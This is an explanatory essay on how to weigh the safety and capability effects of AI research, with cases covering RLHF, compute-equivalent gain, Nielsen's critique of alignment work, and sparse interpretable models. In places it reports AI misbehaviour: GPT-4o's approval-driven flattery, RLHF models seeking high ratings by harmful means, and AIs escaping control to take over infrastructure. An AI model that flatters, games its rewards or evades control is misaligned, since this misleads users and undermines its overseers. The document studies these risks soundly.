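Shapley credit, named after the economist Lloyd Shapley, imagines the teams joining one at a time and averages what each adds over every possible order:

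| | Safety team | Product team | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Added if the safety team joins first | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Added if the product team joins first | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Shapley credit (the average) | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Counterfactual credit | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Counterfactual credit is the right guide for a decision. Suppose a funder can support the safety team at a cost of 5 and knows that the product team will go ahead regardless. The funder would be paying 5 for a benefit of 2, but the safety team's Shapley credit of 6 would make this look like a good deal. However, counterfactual credit assumes that everyone else's behaviour stays fixed. If both teams gave up because their counterfactual credit was low, the whole benefit of 10 would be lost, so people who can coordinate should consider their choices together.

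Shapley credit is better for sharing out recognition afterwards, such as when dividing a prize. The shares always add up to the total, and a team that did useful work gets some credit even if another team could have replaced it. However, the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. If there had been two product teams, each able to produce the 8 alone, the safety team's Shapley credit would fall from 6 to about 4.7, while its counterfactual credit would stay at 2. Someone could therefore change the shares just by describing one company as two.

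Both methods also need estimates of things that never happened, such as what the product team would have achieved alone. Christiano and Habryka were arguing about that estimate, which is set at 8 here. If it were 1, the safety team's counterfactual credit would be 9.

An assessor should use the same method for harm as for benefit. If the numbers in the example measured the acceleration of dangerous AI, the safety team would be responsible for 2 by the counterfactual method and 6 by the Shapley method. A developer who used the Shapley method for benefits and the counterfactual method for harms would take 6 in credit and accept only 2 in blame from the same figures.

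### What later models add

A model trained with RLHF learns from people's ratings, so it learns what people like, which can include flattery. This weakness has become much more visible since 2023. InstructGPT's habit of hedging was an early sign. When asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin, it answered that nobody could accurately predict the result. Ouyang and colleagues suspected they had caused this by telling labellers to reward humility.

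In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, because it had become too flattering. The following month, OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the main reward signal that had kept flattery in check. So rewarding human approval had made the model worse in a way that matters for safety.

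How far this counts against RLHF's inventors again depends on what would have happened without their work. Companies would have noticed that users like agreeable answers even if nobody had published the 2017 paper, and selecting training examples by their ratings can produce flattery without reinforcement learning. Christiano also accepted in 2023 that models trained with RLHF would probably seek high ratings even by harmful means. He saw this as a reason to study the problem early, because he thought it was unrealistic to hope that nobody would ever use RLHF.

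The other large change is that developers now get much of their progress from verifiable rewards, where a program checks the answer, as in DeepSeek's training of R1-Zero. In lecture slides for a textbook on RLHF, Lambert says that supervised fine-tuning teaches a model the question-and-answer format, RLHF makes whole responses richer and more flexible, and verifiable rewards improve performance on questions with checkable answers, an improvement that can carry over to more complex work as an agent.

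If that division is right, RLHF directly improved the reasoning of current models less than the argument over ChatGPT might suggest, and did more to make them pleasant to use. Its indirect contribution could still be large. ChatGPT brought in money that paid for later research, and companies that had already built reinforcement learning systems for RLHF could use that experience when they turned to verifiable rewards. An estimate made today of RLHF's effect on timelines would have to include both the direct and indirect effects, which the 2023 guesses of a few days and a few weeks did not separate.

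## How to put safety and capability effects in one account

Christiano and Habryka argued about RLHF's effects in terms of weeks and dollars, while Ouyang and colleagues had reported its results in terms of preferred answers and toxic text. Judging whether a technique made differential progress requires weighing such figures for safety and capability together. Capability effects are easier to compare because researchers have a fairly standard unit for very different improvements. Most of the difficulty comes from the lack of such a unit for safety.

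### Compute-equivalent gain

Ten more points on a maths test and ten more on a knowledge test may be very different achievements. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements by asking how much extra training compute (the computation spent on training a model) would have had the same effect. The calculation has four steps:

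1. Measure the performance *p* of a model trained with compute *C*, without the technique.
2. Measure the performance *p*\* of the same model with the technique.
3. Estimate *C*′, the compute that a model without the technique would need to reach *p*\*.
4. Divide to get the *compute-equivalent gain* = *C*′/*C*.

If an ordinary model would need five times the compute to match one that uses the technique, the gain is 5. A technique that does nothing has a gain of 1.

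Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments, so they could often give only a lower bound. On TruthfulQA and two summarising benchmarks, the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT did better than the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. OpenAI had trained all sizes of GPT-3 on the same amount of text, which makes compute proportional to size, so the gain is equivalent to increasing training compute by a factor of more than 175/1.3, or about 130.

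Converting the benefit of process supervision into compute required an estimate of how performance grows with compute. Rewarding steps instead of final answers had raised a maths score by about 8 percentage points. A model with roughly 200 times the compute of a smaller one had scored 72 percent against 52, a gap of 20 points. If each doubling of compute adds the same number of points, an 8-point gain is equivalent to using about 8 times the compute (200^(8/20)).

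| Technique | Where they measured it | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | Following instructions, as judged by people | Above 3,900 |
| InstructGPT | TruthfulQA and two summarising benchmarks | Above 130 |
| InstructGPT | Many other language benchmarks | None |
| Process-based instead of outcome-based verification | One maths benchmark | About 8 |
| Toolformer (a model trained to use a calculator, search engine and other tools) | Maths, facts and dates | Above 20 |
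| Toolformer | Translation | None |

These 2023 figures are now mainly of historical interest, and they were rough even then. The 3,900 comes from multiplying 30 by 130, because supervised fine-tuning helped more than a 30-fold increase in model size, and RLHF then helped more than a further 130-fold increase. But the largest model was only about 130 times the size of the smallest, so there was no model with 3,900 times the compute to compare with. Davidson and colleagues also call the figure overly optimistic, because it is based on human preference, which RLHF trains a model to win.

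The table also shows how narrow the gains can be. More training compute improves a model at almost everything, while a calculator only helps with arithmetic, so a gain of 20 on a maths benchmark is worth much less than a 20-fold increase in compute. Researchers may also have chosen to publish results on the benchmarks where their technique did well.

A high figure can mean that extra compute does very little on the benchmark. Davidson and colleagues fitted a trend to results from Minerva, a model trained on scientific text, and got a gain of 1.2 million on one maths benchmark when the model also took a majority vote among its answers. They considered some of these estimates implausible. If scaling never improves a score, no amount of compute can match the technique, and the gain has no finite value. This matters for safety because the properties that scaling doesn't improve are the ones that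 most need separate work.

### Estimates since 2023

The most relevant later estimate is for reasoning models. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025) fits a curve of benchmark scores against pretraining compute for OpenAI's ordinary models, then uses it to estimate how much compute such a model would have needed to match o1, the company's first reasoning model. On GPQA, it would have needed about 9 times the compute of GPT-4o. Comparisons between two versions of Claude gave multipliers from 1 to 100, with a central estimate of about 10.

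The estimates for Claude are based on a guess that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training. They suggest that about half of the gain (on a logarithmic scale) came from letting the model think longer when answering, which costs money on every use. About a tenth of the benchmarks Epoch AI examined showed essentially no improvement from reasoning.

Controlled experiments avoid guesswork about which models to pair. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without particular innovations. Multiplying the separate gains predicted a 21.7-fold combined gain, but the measured gain was 7.9-fold. An assessor who multiplies figures from several papers will therefore tend to overstate the techniques' combined effect.

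Gundlach and colleagues also found that some gains depend on scale. They compared the transformer, the design behind today's language models, with an older design called the LSTM. The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at reaching a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at reaching a higher one. They conclude that compute-equivalent gain varies with compute, so a single number gives the gain at only one level of compute. Most of the other changes they tested gave about the same gain at every size they tried. Still, a safety paper that reports a negligible capability gain on a small model hasn't shown that the gain stays negligible in a large one.

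### Comparing models of equal capability

On the safety side, the basic tool is the matched-capability comparison. Suppose a technique raises a model's capability score from 60 to 70 and cuts its failures on a safety test from 20 to 12 percent. Models that reach 70 without the technique fail 15 percent of the time. The fall of 8 points then has two parts:

(20 − 15) + (15 − 12) = 5 + 3.

Five percentage points of the drop in the failure rate come from the added capability and three from the technique. A developer could truthfully report in a press release that failures fell by 40 percent, but they fell by only 20 percent compared with an equally capable model without the technique.

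This result depends on the 15 percent baseline. If untreated models at 70 still failed 20 percent of the time, the technique would deserve credit for all 8 points, and if they failed 22 percent of the time, for 10. The relationship between capability and safety varies a lot across recent benchmarks. *LPS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents that operate computers over long tasks, found that models better at following instructions were generally safer. It excluded runs in which the agent failed to carry out the task, so weak models didn't look safe just because they got nothing done. *PropensityBench* (2025) found a correlation of only about 0.10 between safety and a popular rating of general quality. On *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), which concerns human rights, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 0.71 higher than Claude Sonnet 4.6 on capability but 0.09 lower on avoiding harm. An assessor therefore can't take the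 baseline from a different safety test.

The best control is the same model with the same extra training, minus the technique. If that isn't available, a larger or later model from the same family is better than a rival's. A score of 70 isn't enough to make a model a good control, because if the model comes from a different company, the 3 points may reflect everything that company does differently. Wang and colleagues adjusted models' safety rankings for capability and found that the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the remaining variation on one set of models and outcomes, and more than half on another.

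The comparison also needs many test cases. With 1,000 cases per model, the 95 percent interval for a difference between 15 and 12 percent runs from about 0 to 6 points, and with 10,000 it runs from about 2 to 4.

Sometimes a technique lowers capability instead, a loss known as an alignment tax. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), a paper on safety training for reasoning models, measures this tax by comparing the trained model with the same model before training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with two safety datasets in which better safety went with a larger loss of general capability. A raw comparison can understate the safety benefit of such a technique. If capability falls from 60 to 55 and the failure rate falls from 20 to 18 percent, the raw improvement is 2 percentage points. But if untreated models with a capability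 of 55 fail 22 percent of the time, the technique has reduced failures by 4 points.

### Ratio, frontier or near-zero rule

An obvious way to combine the two effects is to divide the matched safety gain by the capability change. In the first example, that ratio is 3 points of safety to 10 of capability, or 0.3. The table shows this ratio and two alternatives for four invented techniques.

| Technique | Capability change | Safety gain at equal capability | Ratio | Safer than untreated models of equal capability? | Capability change within 1 point? |
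|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +10 | +3 | 0.3 | Yes | No |
| B | +0.1 | +1 | 10 | Yes | Yes |
| C | −0.1 | +1 | −10 | Yes | Yes |
| D | −10 | −3 | 0.3 | No | No |

B and C are the same in practice, since no benchmark can reliably detect a difference of 0.2 points, but their ratios are at opposite ends of the scale. A and D have the same ratio, although A improves both scores and D worsens both. The ratio is undefined when the capability change is zero.

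A published ratio with capability in the numerator has the same weakness. *SAHOO* (2026), a paper on AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves, divides the gain in quality by the accumulated drift from the original alignment. A quality gain of 5 with a drift of 0.5 gives 10, and the same gain with a drift of 0.01 gives 500. So the better a system preserves its alignment, the more the ratio depends on tiny errors in measuring the drift.

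A frontier plot puts capability on one axis and safety on the other, to show which techniques improve one without reducing the other. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) uses such a plot to study how to remove dangerous knowledge from a model. Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless stand-in for the dangerous subject and biology as the neighbouring subject worth keeping. They compared dropping whole documents about medicine from the training data with dropping only the medical tokens (words or parts of words), and varied the amount removed from 3 to 50 percent of all tokens. For the same loss of medical ability, removing tokens consistently did less damage to biology. That makes it the better method regardless of how much weight one gives to removing medicine or keeping biology.

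For this kind of safety work, compute can serve as the unit for both safety and capability effects. In Rathi and Radford's largest models, removing tokens set medical ability back as much as a 7,000-fold cut in training compute would have, while removing documents was equivalent to about a 30-fold cut. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar measure for a model with modules that a developer can switch off for some users. Its compute ratio is the fraction of an ordinary model's training compute that would give the same performance. In a small test on children's stories, the ratio was 0.94 for general material, averaged 0.95 for topics that were kept, and fell to 0.61 for one topic that was switched off. Compute works as a common unit here only because the safety property is the absence of a capability, and a property such as honesty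 has no obvious equivalent in compute.

A frontier plot can show that a model is safer than others of equal capability, but not whether added capability is desirable. If one technique adds 10 points of capability and 3 of safety, and another adds no capability and 2 of safety, a developer will prefer the first because it sells capability. Someone who worries about the pace of AI may see those 10 points as a harm and prefer the second.

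Under a near-zero rule, work earns safety credit only if it hardly changes general capabilities. The rule avoids the argument about what capability is worth, and a funder can apply it without much expertise. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a method that might pass. The method adds synthetic text to a model's pretraining data to improve the model's alignment from the start, and it appears to have only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

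But the verdict depends on which benchmarks the assessor chooses. InstructGPT would have passed on the many language benchmarks where it gained nothing, and failed on instruction following, where it gained a lot. An experiment too small to detect a 5-point gain also can't show that the gain is near zero. And the rule rejects technique A even if its 3 points of safety far outweigh the harm its added capability might do.

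The most informative practice is to report the matched safety gain and the capability change side by side, each with its uncertainty, rather than as a ratio, which adds no information beyond the two numbers. A near-zero rule is a reasonable shortcut for a funder with many proposals and little time.

### Dates instead of scores

For people worried about catastrophes, the order of events matters more than scores. Let

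*margin* = date of dangerous capability − date of adequate safety.

If AI systems become able to cause some disaster in month 30 and adequate protection against it is ready in month 26, the margin is four months. If the protection isn't ready until month 32, the margin is minus two months, and people are exposed for those two months.

Suppose a technique brings adequate safety forward by three months and dangerous capability forward by two weeks. The margin grows by about two and a half months. In the second case above, the margin would go from minus two months to plus half a month, which is worth far more than adding the same amount to a margin of several years.

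This only works if the safety gain applies to the danger in question, so each danger needs its own account. A method that makes models more honest with their users may do nothing to stop someone from stealing a model and using it to attack a power grid. For that danger, the capability still arrives two weeks earlier but adequate safety does not, so the margin shrinks by two weeks.

Protection usually has several parts, and it is adequate only when the last of them is ready. Suppose a company needs a reliable monitor, due in month 20, and secure storage for its models, due in month 26. If a technique delivers the monitor three months early, the company still won't have adequate protection until month 26. Unless having the monitor early helps in some other way, the technique makes the margin worse if it speeds up capabilities even slightly.

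Compute-equivalent gain offers a rough way to estimate the capability date. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that better algorithms and data cut the training compute needed for a given capability about 10-fold a year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold. The compute budgets of notable models have also grown about 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. Together these make 41-fold growth a year in effective compute. A gain of *G* is then worth

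*years of progress* = log *G* / log 41.

A gain of 8 across all capabilities would bring capability forward by about seven months, or five to twelve months over Epoch AI's interval. A technique that brings capability forward by two weeks has a general gain of only about 1.15. Readers can use this conversion to check a developer who reports a large gain but claims a negligible effect on timelines, or a critic who converts a gain on one maths benchmark into months.

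The yearly rate is very uncertain. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* puts it outside that interval, based on the models that reached each level of capability with the least compute. Epoch AI also warns that existing estimates don't fully capture improvements made after pretraining, when most safety techniques are applied. The trend also already includes techniques like the one under assessment. Counting the whole gain as acceleration assumes that nobody else would have found the technique. The estimates for RLHF, from days to weeks, were so small partly because Christiano thought somebody else would have found it.

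The safety date has no comparable trend, so someone has to decide what "adequate" means, list what is missing and guess when each part will be ready. The three-month figure in the example would be the least reliable number in any real account.

### Exposure, indirect effects and adoption

A fall in failures isn't yet a fall in risk. Hendrycks and Mazeika borrow a "notional" equation from risk analysis:

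*risk* = *hazard* × *exposure* × *vulnerability*.

Failure rates don't measure how much a model is used. Suppose the technique that cut failures from 20 to 12 percent also makes the model so useful that people give it twice as much work. It used to do 100 tasks and fail 20, and now it does 200 and fails 24, so there is more harm than last year. But if people would otherwise have given the same 200 tasks to an untreated model with a capability score of 70, that model would have failed 30, so the technique has prevented 6 failures. Failures also differ in severity. One might be a rude reply and another a working cyberattack, and there is no agreed way to weigh them against each other.

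Some safety work has no immediate effect to measure. Hendrycks and Mazeika argue that demanding a direct link between a project and a particular failure excludes many important causes in complex systems, such as safety culture, the cost of safety features and the resources of safety teams. They give the early internet as an example of the harm from delay, since the designers of many of its protocols gave little thought to security and it remains less secure than it could have been. A new benchmark might also prevent no failures for years and then shape how a whole field works.

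The argument is sound, but an assessor can check very little of it. Capability work also has indirect effects, since a successful product attracts investors, students and competitors. An account that includes a safety paper's influence on the field's culture should also include the money the paper's technique brings in.

Adoption can matter as much as the size of the effect, and *Alignment Pretraining* lists difficulty of implementation and lost capability among the things that discourage it. Suppose four in five developers adopt a method that prevents 3 failures per 100 tasks, and one in ten adopts a method that prevents 6. If all developers have equal use, the first method prevents an average of 2.4 failures per 100 tasks and the second prevents 0.6. Any capability gain from a method spreads just as widely, and may spread further, because a developer who cares little about safety can copy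 only the part that improves performance.

### Nielsen's argument against alignment as the goal

Nielsen (2025) raises the most radical objection to what counts as safety work, arguing in *ASI existential risk* that much alignment work brings catastrophe closer. ASI, or artificial superintelligence, means systems that outperform people at virtually any intellectual task and can also act in the physical world.

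Nielsen thinks the basic danger is the power superintelligent systems confer, whoever or whatever controls them. Deep knowledge of nature has good and bad uses. If some cheap and easily made technology could kill most of humanity, superintelligence would help people find it sooner. An aligned system may refuse to help, but other groups will build systems that will help, and people can remove safeguards from models they can download. Nielsen cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of fine-tuning made an open model far more helpful for producing pandemic agents.

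Alignment makes AI more acceptable to customers, governments and the media, and so more profitable. Nielsen's main example is RLHF's role in ChatGPT's success. He calls alignment "market-supplied safety" because companies will pay for it anyway. The market doesn't supply governance, defences against dangerous technologies or ways of stopping their spread, and he thinks additional effort should nearly always go to these.

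In terms of the margin, Nielsen claims that alignment work makes the dangerous capability arrive sooner but hardly moves the date when society can cope with it. He doesn't deny that AI systems might escape control, or that alignment reduces some risks. He compares alignment work to arm strength for an Olympic swimmer, which helps up to a point but harms the swimmer's chances if they train nothing else.

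Steve Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and colleague of Nielsen's, replied that if a single superintelligence dominates the world, alignment *is* the goal, because everything depends on that system's aims. Nielsen answered that alignment would still be one goal among several, and that plenty of alignment work would still get done. He added that alignment work has probably brought such a system closer while making it less likely that only one will dominate, and called the issue "genuinely very complicated".

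Another reply is that an aligned superintelligence might itself decline to develop technologies that human institutions can't manage, or help defend against them. This doesn't answer the worry about proliferation, because a careful developer's model declining to build a technology doesn't stop a careless developer's model from building it. Two further replies give reasons to work on alignment that don't depend on its commercial value. An AI that escaped control might not need any new weapon, since it could gradually take over infrastructure and robots much like those that already exist. And if better governance and defences only buy time, someone still has to use that time to solve alignment.

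Nielsen's argument is most convincing for techniques that companies need in order to sell their products, such as RLHF. It applies less to work with little commercial value, such as removing dangerous knowledge from a model, although that too protects only against models whose developers do it. Nielsen also doesn't estimate how much alignment work speeds up AI, which matters because a speedup of two weeks calls for a different response than a speedup of two years.

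### Opposite signs from the same figures

Two careful people can accept the same measurements and still disagree about whether a technique did any good. Let *s* be the number of months by which it brings safety forward and *c* the number by which it brings dangerous capability forward. Let *w* be the share of the total danger that the safety gain bears on. If a month of margin is equally valuable for every danger, then

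*average change in margin* = *w* × *s* − *c*.

Suppose the technique makes models less likely to escape their developers' control, and *s* is three months. One accountant thinks loss of control makes up 80 percent of the danger. The other, who finds Nielsen persuasive, puts it at 10 percent and worries mainly about what people will do with the technology.

| | Loss of control is 80% of the danger | Loss of control is 10% of the danger |
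|---|---|---|
| Capability arrives two weeks earlier | +1.9 months | −0.2 months |
| Capability arrives two months earlier | +0.4 months | −1.7 months |

The result is positive only when *w* is greater than *c*/*s*. With an acceleration of two weeks, the share must be above one sixth, so a person can be fairly sceptical about loss of control and still welcome the technique. With two months, it must be above two thirds. Someone who counts only the technique's direct effect on performance gets the two-week estimate, while someone who also counts the investment that a successful product attracts may well get two months.

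Better experiments and better records of who worked on what could narrow disagreement about *s* and *c*. The value of *w* depends on how AI is most likely to cause a catastrophe, which no benchmark measures. Assessors who publish only the net figure hide their judgement about *w*, so it is better to publish all three numbers and let readers substitute their own.

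## What did the design give up? The case of sparsity

A measured gain in safety doesn't show why a developer chose a technique. Outsiders can't observe the reason directly, but they can often find out what the developer gave up. Accepting worse performance to get a safety property is better evidence of a safety motive than adding a safety feature that also makes the product faster or smarter.

Sparse models are a good test of this reasoning because developers have built them for very different purposes and given up very different amounts to do so. A model is sparse if most of its internal parts are zero or unused at any one time. Many large language models are sparse because this saves computation. In 2025 OpenAI built another kind of sparse model so that people could follow what it does, even though it needs far more computation than an ordinary model.

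### From cost to motive

Bayes' rule shows how much a choice should change an observer's mind:

*odds of a safety motive after the choice* = *odds before* × *P*(choice, given a safety motive) / *P*(choice, given other motives).

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 50 percent chance that a developer cares mainly about safety. If 80 percent of safety-minded developers and 60 percent of others would adopt a design that slightly improves performance, seeing the developer adopt it raises that probability to only 57 percent. If 20 percent of safety-minded developers and 2 percent of others would adopt a design that makes models much more expensive, seeing the developer adopt it raises the probability to 91 percent. Rejecting the expensive design lowers the probability only to 45 percent, because most safety-minded developers would reject it too.

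The 91 percent depends heavily on the 2 percent, and developers can have many reasons unrelated to safety for accepting a loss of performance or efficiency. They may have misjudged the loss, want a reputation for caution, or hope the design will become efficient later. Some of these designs also have ordinary commercial uses. DeepSeek gave up a little performance to keep R1's reasoning in one language, but readable text is useful in any product. If such reasons raise the 2 percent to 10, the probability of a safety motive falls from 91 to 67 percent.

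The cost of an efficiency loss also depends on the model. Making a flagship product half as efficient could be very expensive for a company, while making a small research model a thousand times less efficient might cost less than an engineer's salary. An observer should therefore convert a percentage or multiple into money, staff time or lost sales before drawing conclusions.

A designer with a safety motive may still choose a design without an alignment tax, since other companies are more likely to copy a method that requires no sacrifice. So a real sacrifice should raise an observer's confidence in a safety motive, but the absence of a sacrifice shouldn't lower it much.

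### Unused experts and missing connections

A language model has many weights, which set how strongly its units, called neurons, affect one another. A neuron's activation is its value on a particular input. In an ordinary, dense model, nearly all the weights are nonzero, and the model uses all of them to process every token.

A mixture-of-experts model replaces some of its layers with many smaller networks, the experts. For each token, a component called the router gives every expert a score and selects the few with the highest scores. Only these experts process the token, and the layer adds up their results:

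*output* = Σ *g*ᵢ × *E*ᵢ(*token*),

where *E*ᵢ is what selected expert *i* produces and *g*ᵢ is the weight the router gives it. Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, credit a 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and co-authors, along with later work, with showing that such models can use only 2 to 15 percent of their parameters on each input. A developer can then make a model much larger without making each token much more expensive. According to Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, mixture-of-experts designs have become the dominant choice for scaling language models, and developers adopt them mainly for efficiency. Among open-weight models, Mixtral 8x7B uses a quarter of its experts for each token and Qwen3-30B-A3B about 6 percent.

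In a weight-sparse model, most of the weights are zero, so each neuron has only a few connections. A mixture-of-experts model is dense in this sense, because almost every weight inside its experts is nonzero. A reader therefore can't infer a motive from the word "sparse" in an announcement without knowing what is sparse.

### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

OpenAI's project is in mechanistic interpretability, where researchers try to work out the algorithms inside a trained model. One obstacle is that many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Interpretability counts towards safety because people might use it to notice deception or other dangerous behaviour before it does damage, but it doesn't prevent harm by itself.

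Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, tried to keep circuits from becoming tangled during training. They trained small transformers on Python code written by other OpenAI models. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They started with a dense model and gradually reduced the number of weights they kept, usually over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero.

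They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which a model chooses between two ways of continuing a piece of code. One task is to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, a program searched for the smallest part of the model, or circuit, that could do the task when every other neuron was frozen at its average activation. The target was a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86 percent for the right continuation.

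Circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. Many safety claims lack this kind of matched-capability comparison.

The circuit for quotation marks has only nine connections. Near the start of the model, one neuron detects an opening quote and another registers whether it is single or double. Later, an attention head, which looks back at earlier tokens, uses the first signal to find the quote and copies the second signal to the end of the string. Freezing the rest of the model leaves this ability nearly intact, and removing the circuit that the program found for a task badly damages performance on that task.

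More convincing evidence came from a circuit that tracks how deeply a list is nested. Gao and colleagues used it to predict a new failure, which is a harder test of understanding than finding a small circuit. The circuit averages a signal for open brackets over all the text so far, so they expected a very long list to dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

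However, they worked through only three circuits by hand, choosing ones that looked simple, and spent about a day on each. Some neurons still had several functions. The circuits also don't fully pass a stricter test called causal scrubbing, which replaces the supposedly irrelevant activations with values from other inputs instead of freezing them at an average.

Gao and colleagues report that their sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of comparable capability, which is a compute-equivalent gain of 0.001 to 0.01. Much of this penalty comes from hardware. An Nvidia H100 chip performs about 989 trillion operations a second when it multiplies solid blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion on other work, and scattered nonzero weights don't form solid blocks. Better software could reduce the penalty, but Gao and colleagues think such models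 are unlikely ever to reach frontier capabilities.

OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), the announcement of this work, says that interpretability supports better oversight and early warning of "unsafe or strategically misaligned behavior". What the design gave up makes this motive more believable, since the design would be a poor choice for building a better coding assistant. But OpenAI accepted this loss on small models. Most experiments used models with 8 layers and a width of 2,048, and 35 billion tokens of training data. By a common rule of thumb, one pass over that data takes less than a thousandth of the computation used to train GPT-3 in 2020.

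In the announcement, OpenAI also calls the project "a very ambitious bet" and hopes for more efficient methods that "might be easier to put in production". A bet on later efficiency therefore partly explains the design, and scientific curiosity presumably does too. The design is good evidence that the team wanted to understand models, but weak evidence of what OpenAI would give up in a product it sells.

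Later research has extended the interpretability result without removing the trade-off. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) examines whether people can explain single weights instead of whole circuits. It covers OpenAI's sparse model, a matched pair of sparse and dense models trained on simple stories, and the dense model Pythia-70m. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in the sparse models had individual explanations, far more than in the dense ones. The result for nonzero weights is the informative one because the study also counts zero weights as trivially interpretable, which would automatically explain 99.9 percent of the weights in a model where 999 in 1,000 are zero.

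A November survey, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), reports that weight-sparse training still needs substantially more computation than ordinary training. Preserving interpretability also remains difficult beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters, far fewer than GPT-3's 175 billion.

### Are mixture-of-experts models easier to understand?

Developers adopted mixture-of-experts models to save computation, but the design could also help safety. If each expert handled one recognisable subject, people could learn something about a model's reasoning by seeing which experts it used.

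In *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025) found that very small models had less superposition when they used a smaller share of their experts. They suggest that sparse routing could make models more interpretable without reducing performance.

Herbst and colleagues looked for the same pattern in 12 real language models. They trained simple classifiers to recognise 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a type of code, from the activations of a few neurons. If one neuron is enough, the model probably has a neuron dedicated to that concept. Single-neuron classifiers did consistently better on mixture-of-experts models than on dense models. The gap was wider for models that used a smaller share of their experts, such as Qwen3-30B-A3B, and narrower for Mixtral.

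Size alone doesn't explain the difference. OLMoE, which has 7 billion parameters and uses about 1 billion per token, did better than a dense 7-billion-parameter model from the same family. But the method itself favours mixture-of-experts models. For each concept, Herbst and colleagues picked the best expert in the best layer, and a model with dozens of experts per layer has many more candidates than a dense one. They also tested each expert only on tokens the router had sent it, so the router had already done some of the sorting.

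Studies of the experts themselves are less encouraging. For each expert, Lasy and colleagues found the 20 features that best predicted when the router would choose it and grouped them by meaning. An expert with a single subject would have all 20 in one group, while random features would fall into about 16.6 groups. The experts in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b averaged 11.3 groups and those in OLMoE 10.8, so they are more coherent than chance but far from specialists.

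*The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs* (Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick, 2026) found that when different models answered the same maths question, their patterns of expert use overlapped by about 60 percent, no more than when the questions were entirely different. *The Illusion of Specialization* (2026) cites earlier analyses that similarly found that experts often mixed unrelated functions and that routing matched human subject areas only weakly.

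These findings are partly compatible, because an expert can contain clean neurons and still handle many unrelated topics. The remaining dispute is about whole experts. Herbst and colleagues argue that experts specialise in narrow operations, such as closing brackets in LaTeX, and that researchers can interpret an expert as a unit. Lasy and colleagues think an explanation of an expert has to combine several unrelated features. With that approach, their explanations of routing in gpt-oss-20b scored 0.49, compared with 0.30 for explanations based on which tokens each expert receives.

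So there may be a modest interpretability benefit, and it might grow as models become sparser. The developers deserve little credit for it, though, because they weren't aiming for it and would have built the models anyway to save money. None of these studies shows that anyone found a dangerous behaviour more easily because a model had experts.

Researchers can also adapt the design deliberately, as Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) do in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*. Their model, MoE-X, keeps most activations inside each expert at zero and changes the router to favour the experts with the sparsest activations. In tests on chess and ordinary text, it was much more interpretable than dense models and performed about as well. Its changes to the standard design are evidence of an interpretability motive, even though it gave up no performance.

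### Softmax linear units

Anthropic tried to get interpretability almost for free in 2022. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function, the formula that turns a neuron's input into its activation. Their version, SoLU, is

SoLU(*x*) = *x* × softmax(*x*),

where *x* lists the inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for larger inputs. Strong signals therefore suppress weak ones. Inputs of (4, 1, 4, 1) become roughly (2, 0, 2, 0). A concept that uses one neuron strongly, as in (4, 0, 0, 0), passes through almost unchanged, while one spread evenly over four neurons, as in (1, 1, 1, 1), shrinks to a quarter of its strength. This encourages the model to give each concept its own neuron.

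At first, a model with SoLU performed like an ordinary model 30 to 50 percent smaller. Elhage and colleagues then added a LayerNorm, which rescales a layer's activations to a standard size. With this addition, models of up to about 50 billion parameters performed like ordinary models between 0.95 and 1.05 times their size, and training was less than 1 percent slower.

To measure interpretability, three of the researchers looked at text that strongly activated a neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They had a minute or two to find one rule that explained at least 80 percent of the strongest activations. In models of 1 to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 35 percent of ordinary neurons and 60 percent of SoLU neurons. In the largest model, with 64 layers, the figures were 33 and 42 percent. They tested only 60 neurons from each version of that model, and the 95 percent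 interval for the 9-point difference runs from about −8 to +26 points. SoLU may therefore have had no benefit in the largest model, where it mattered most.

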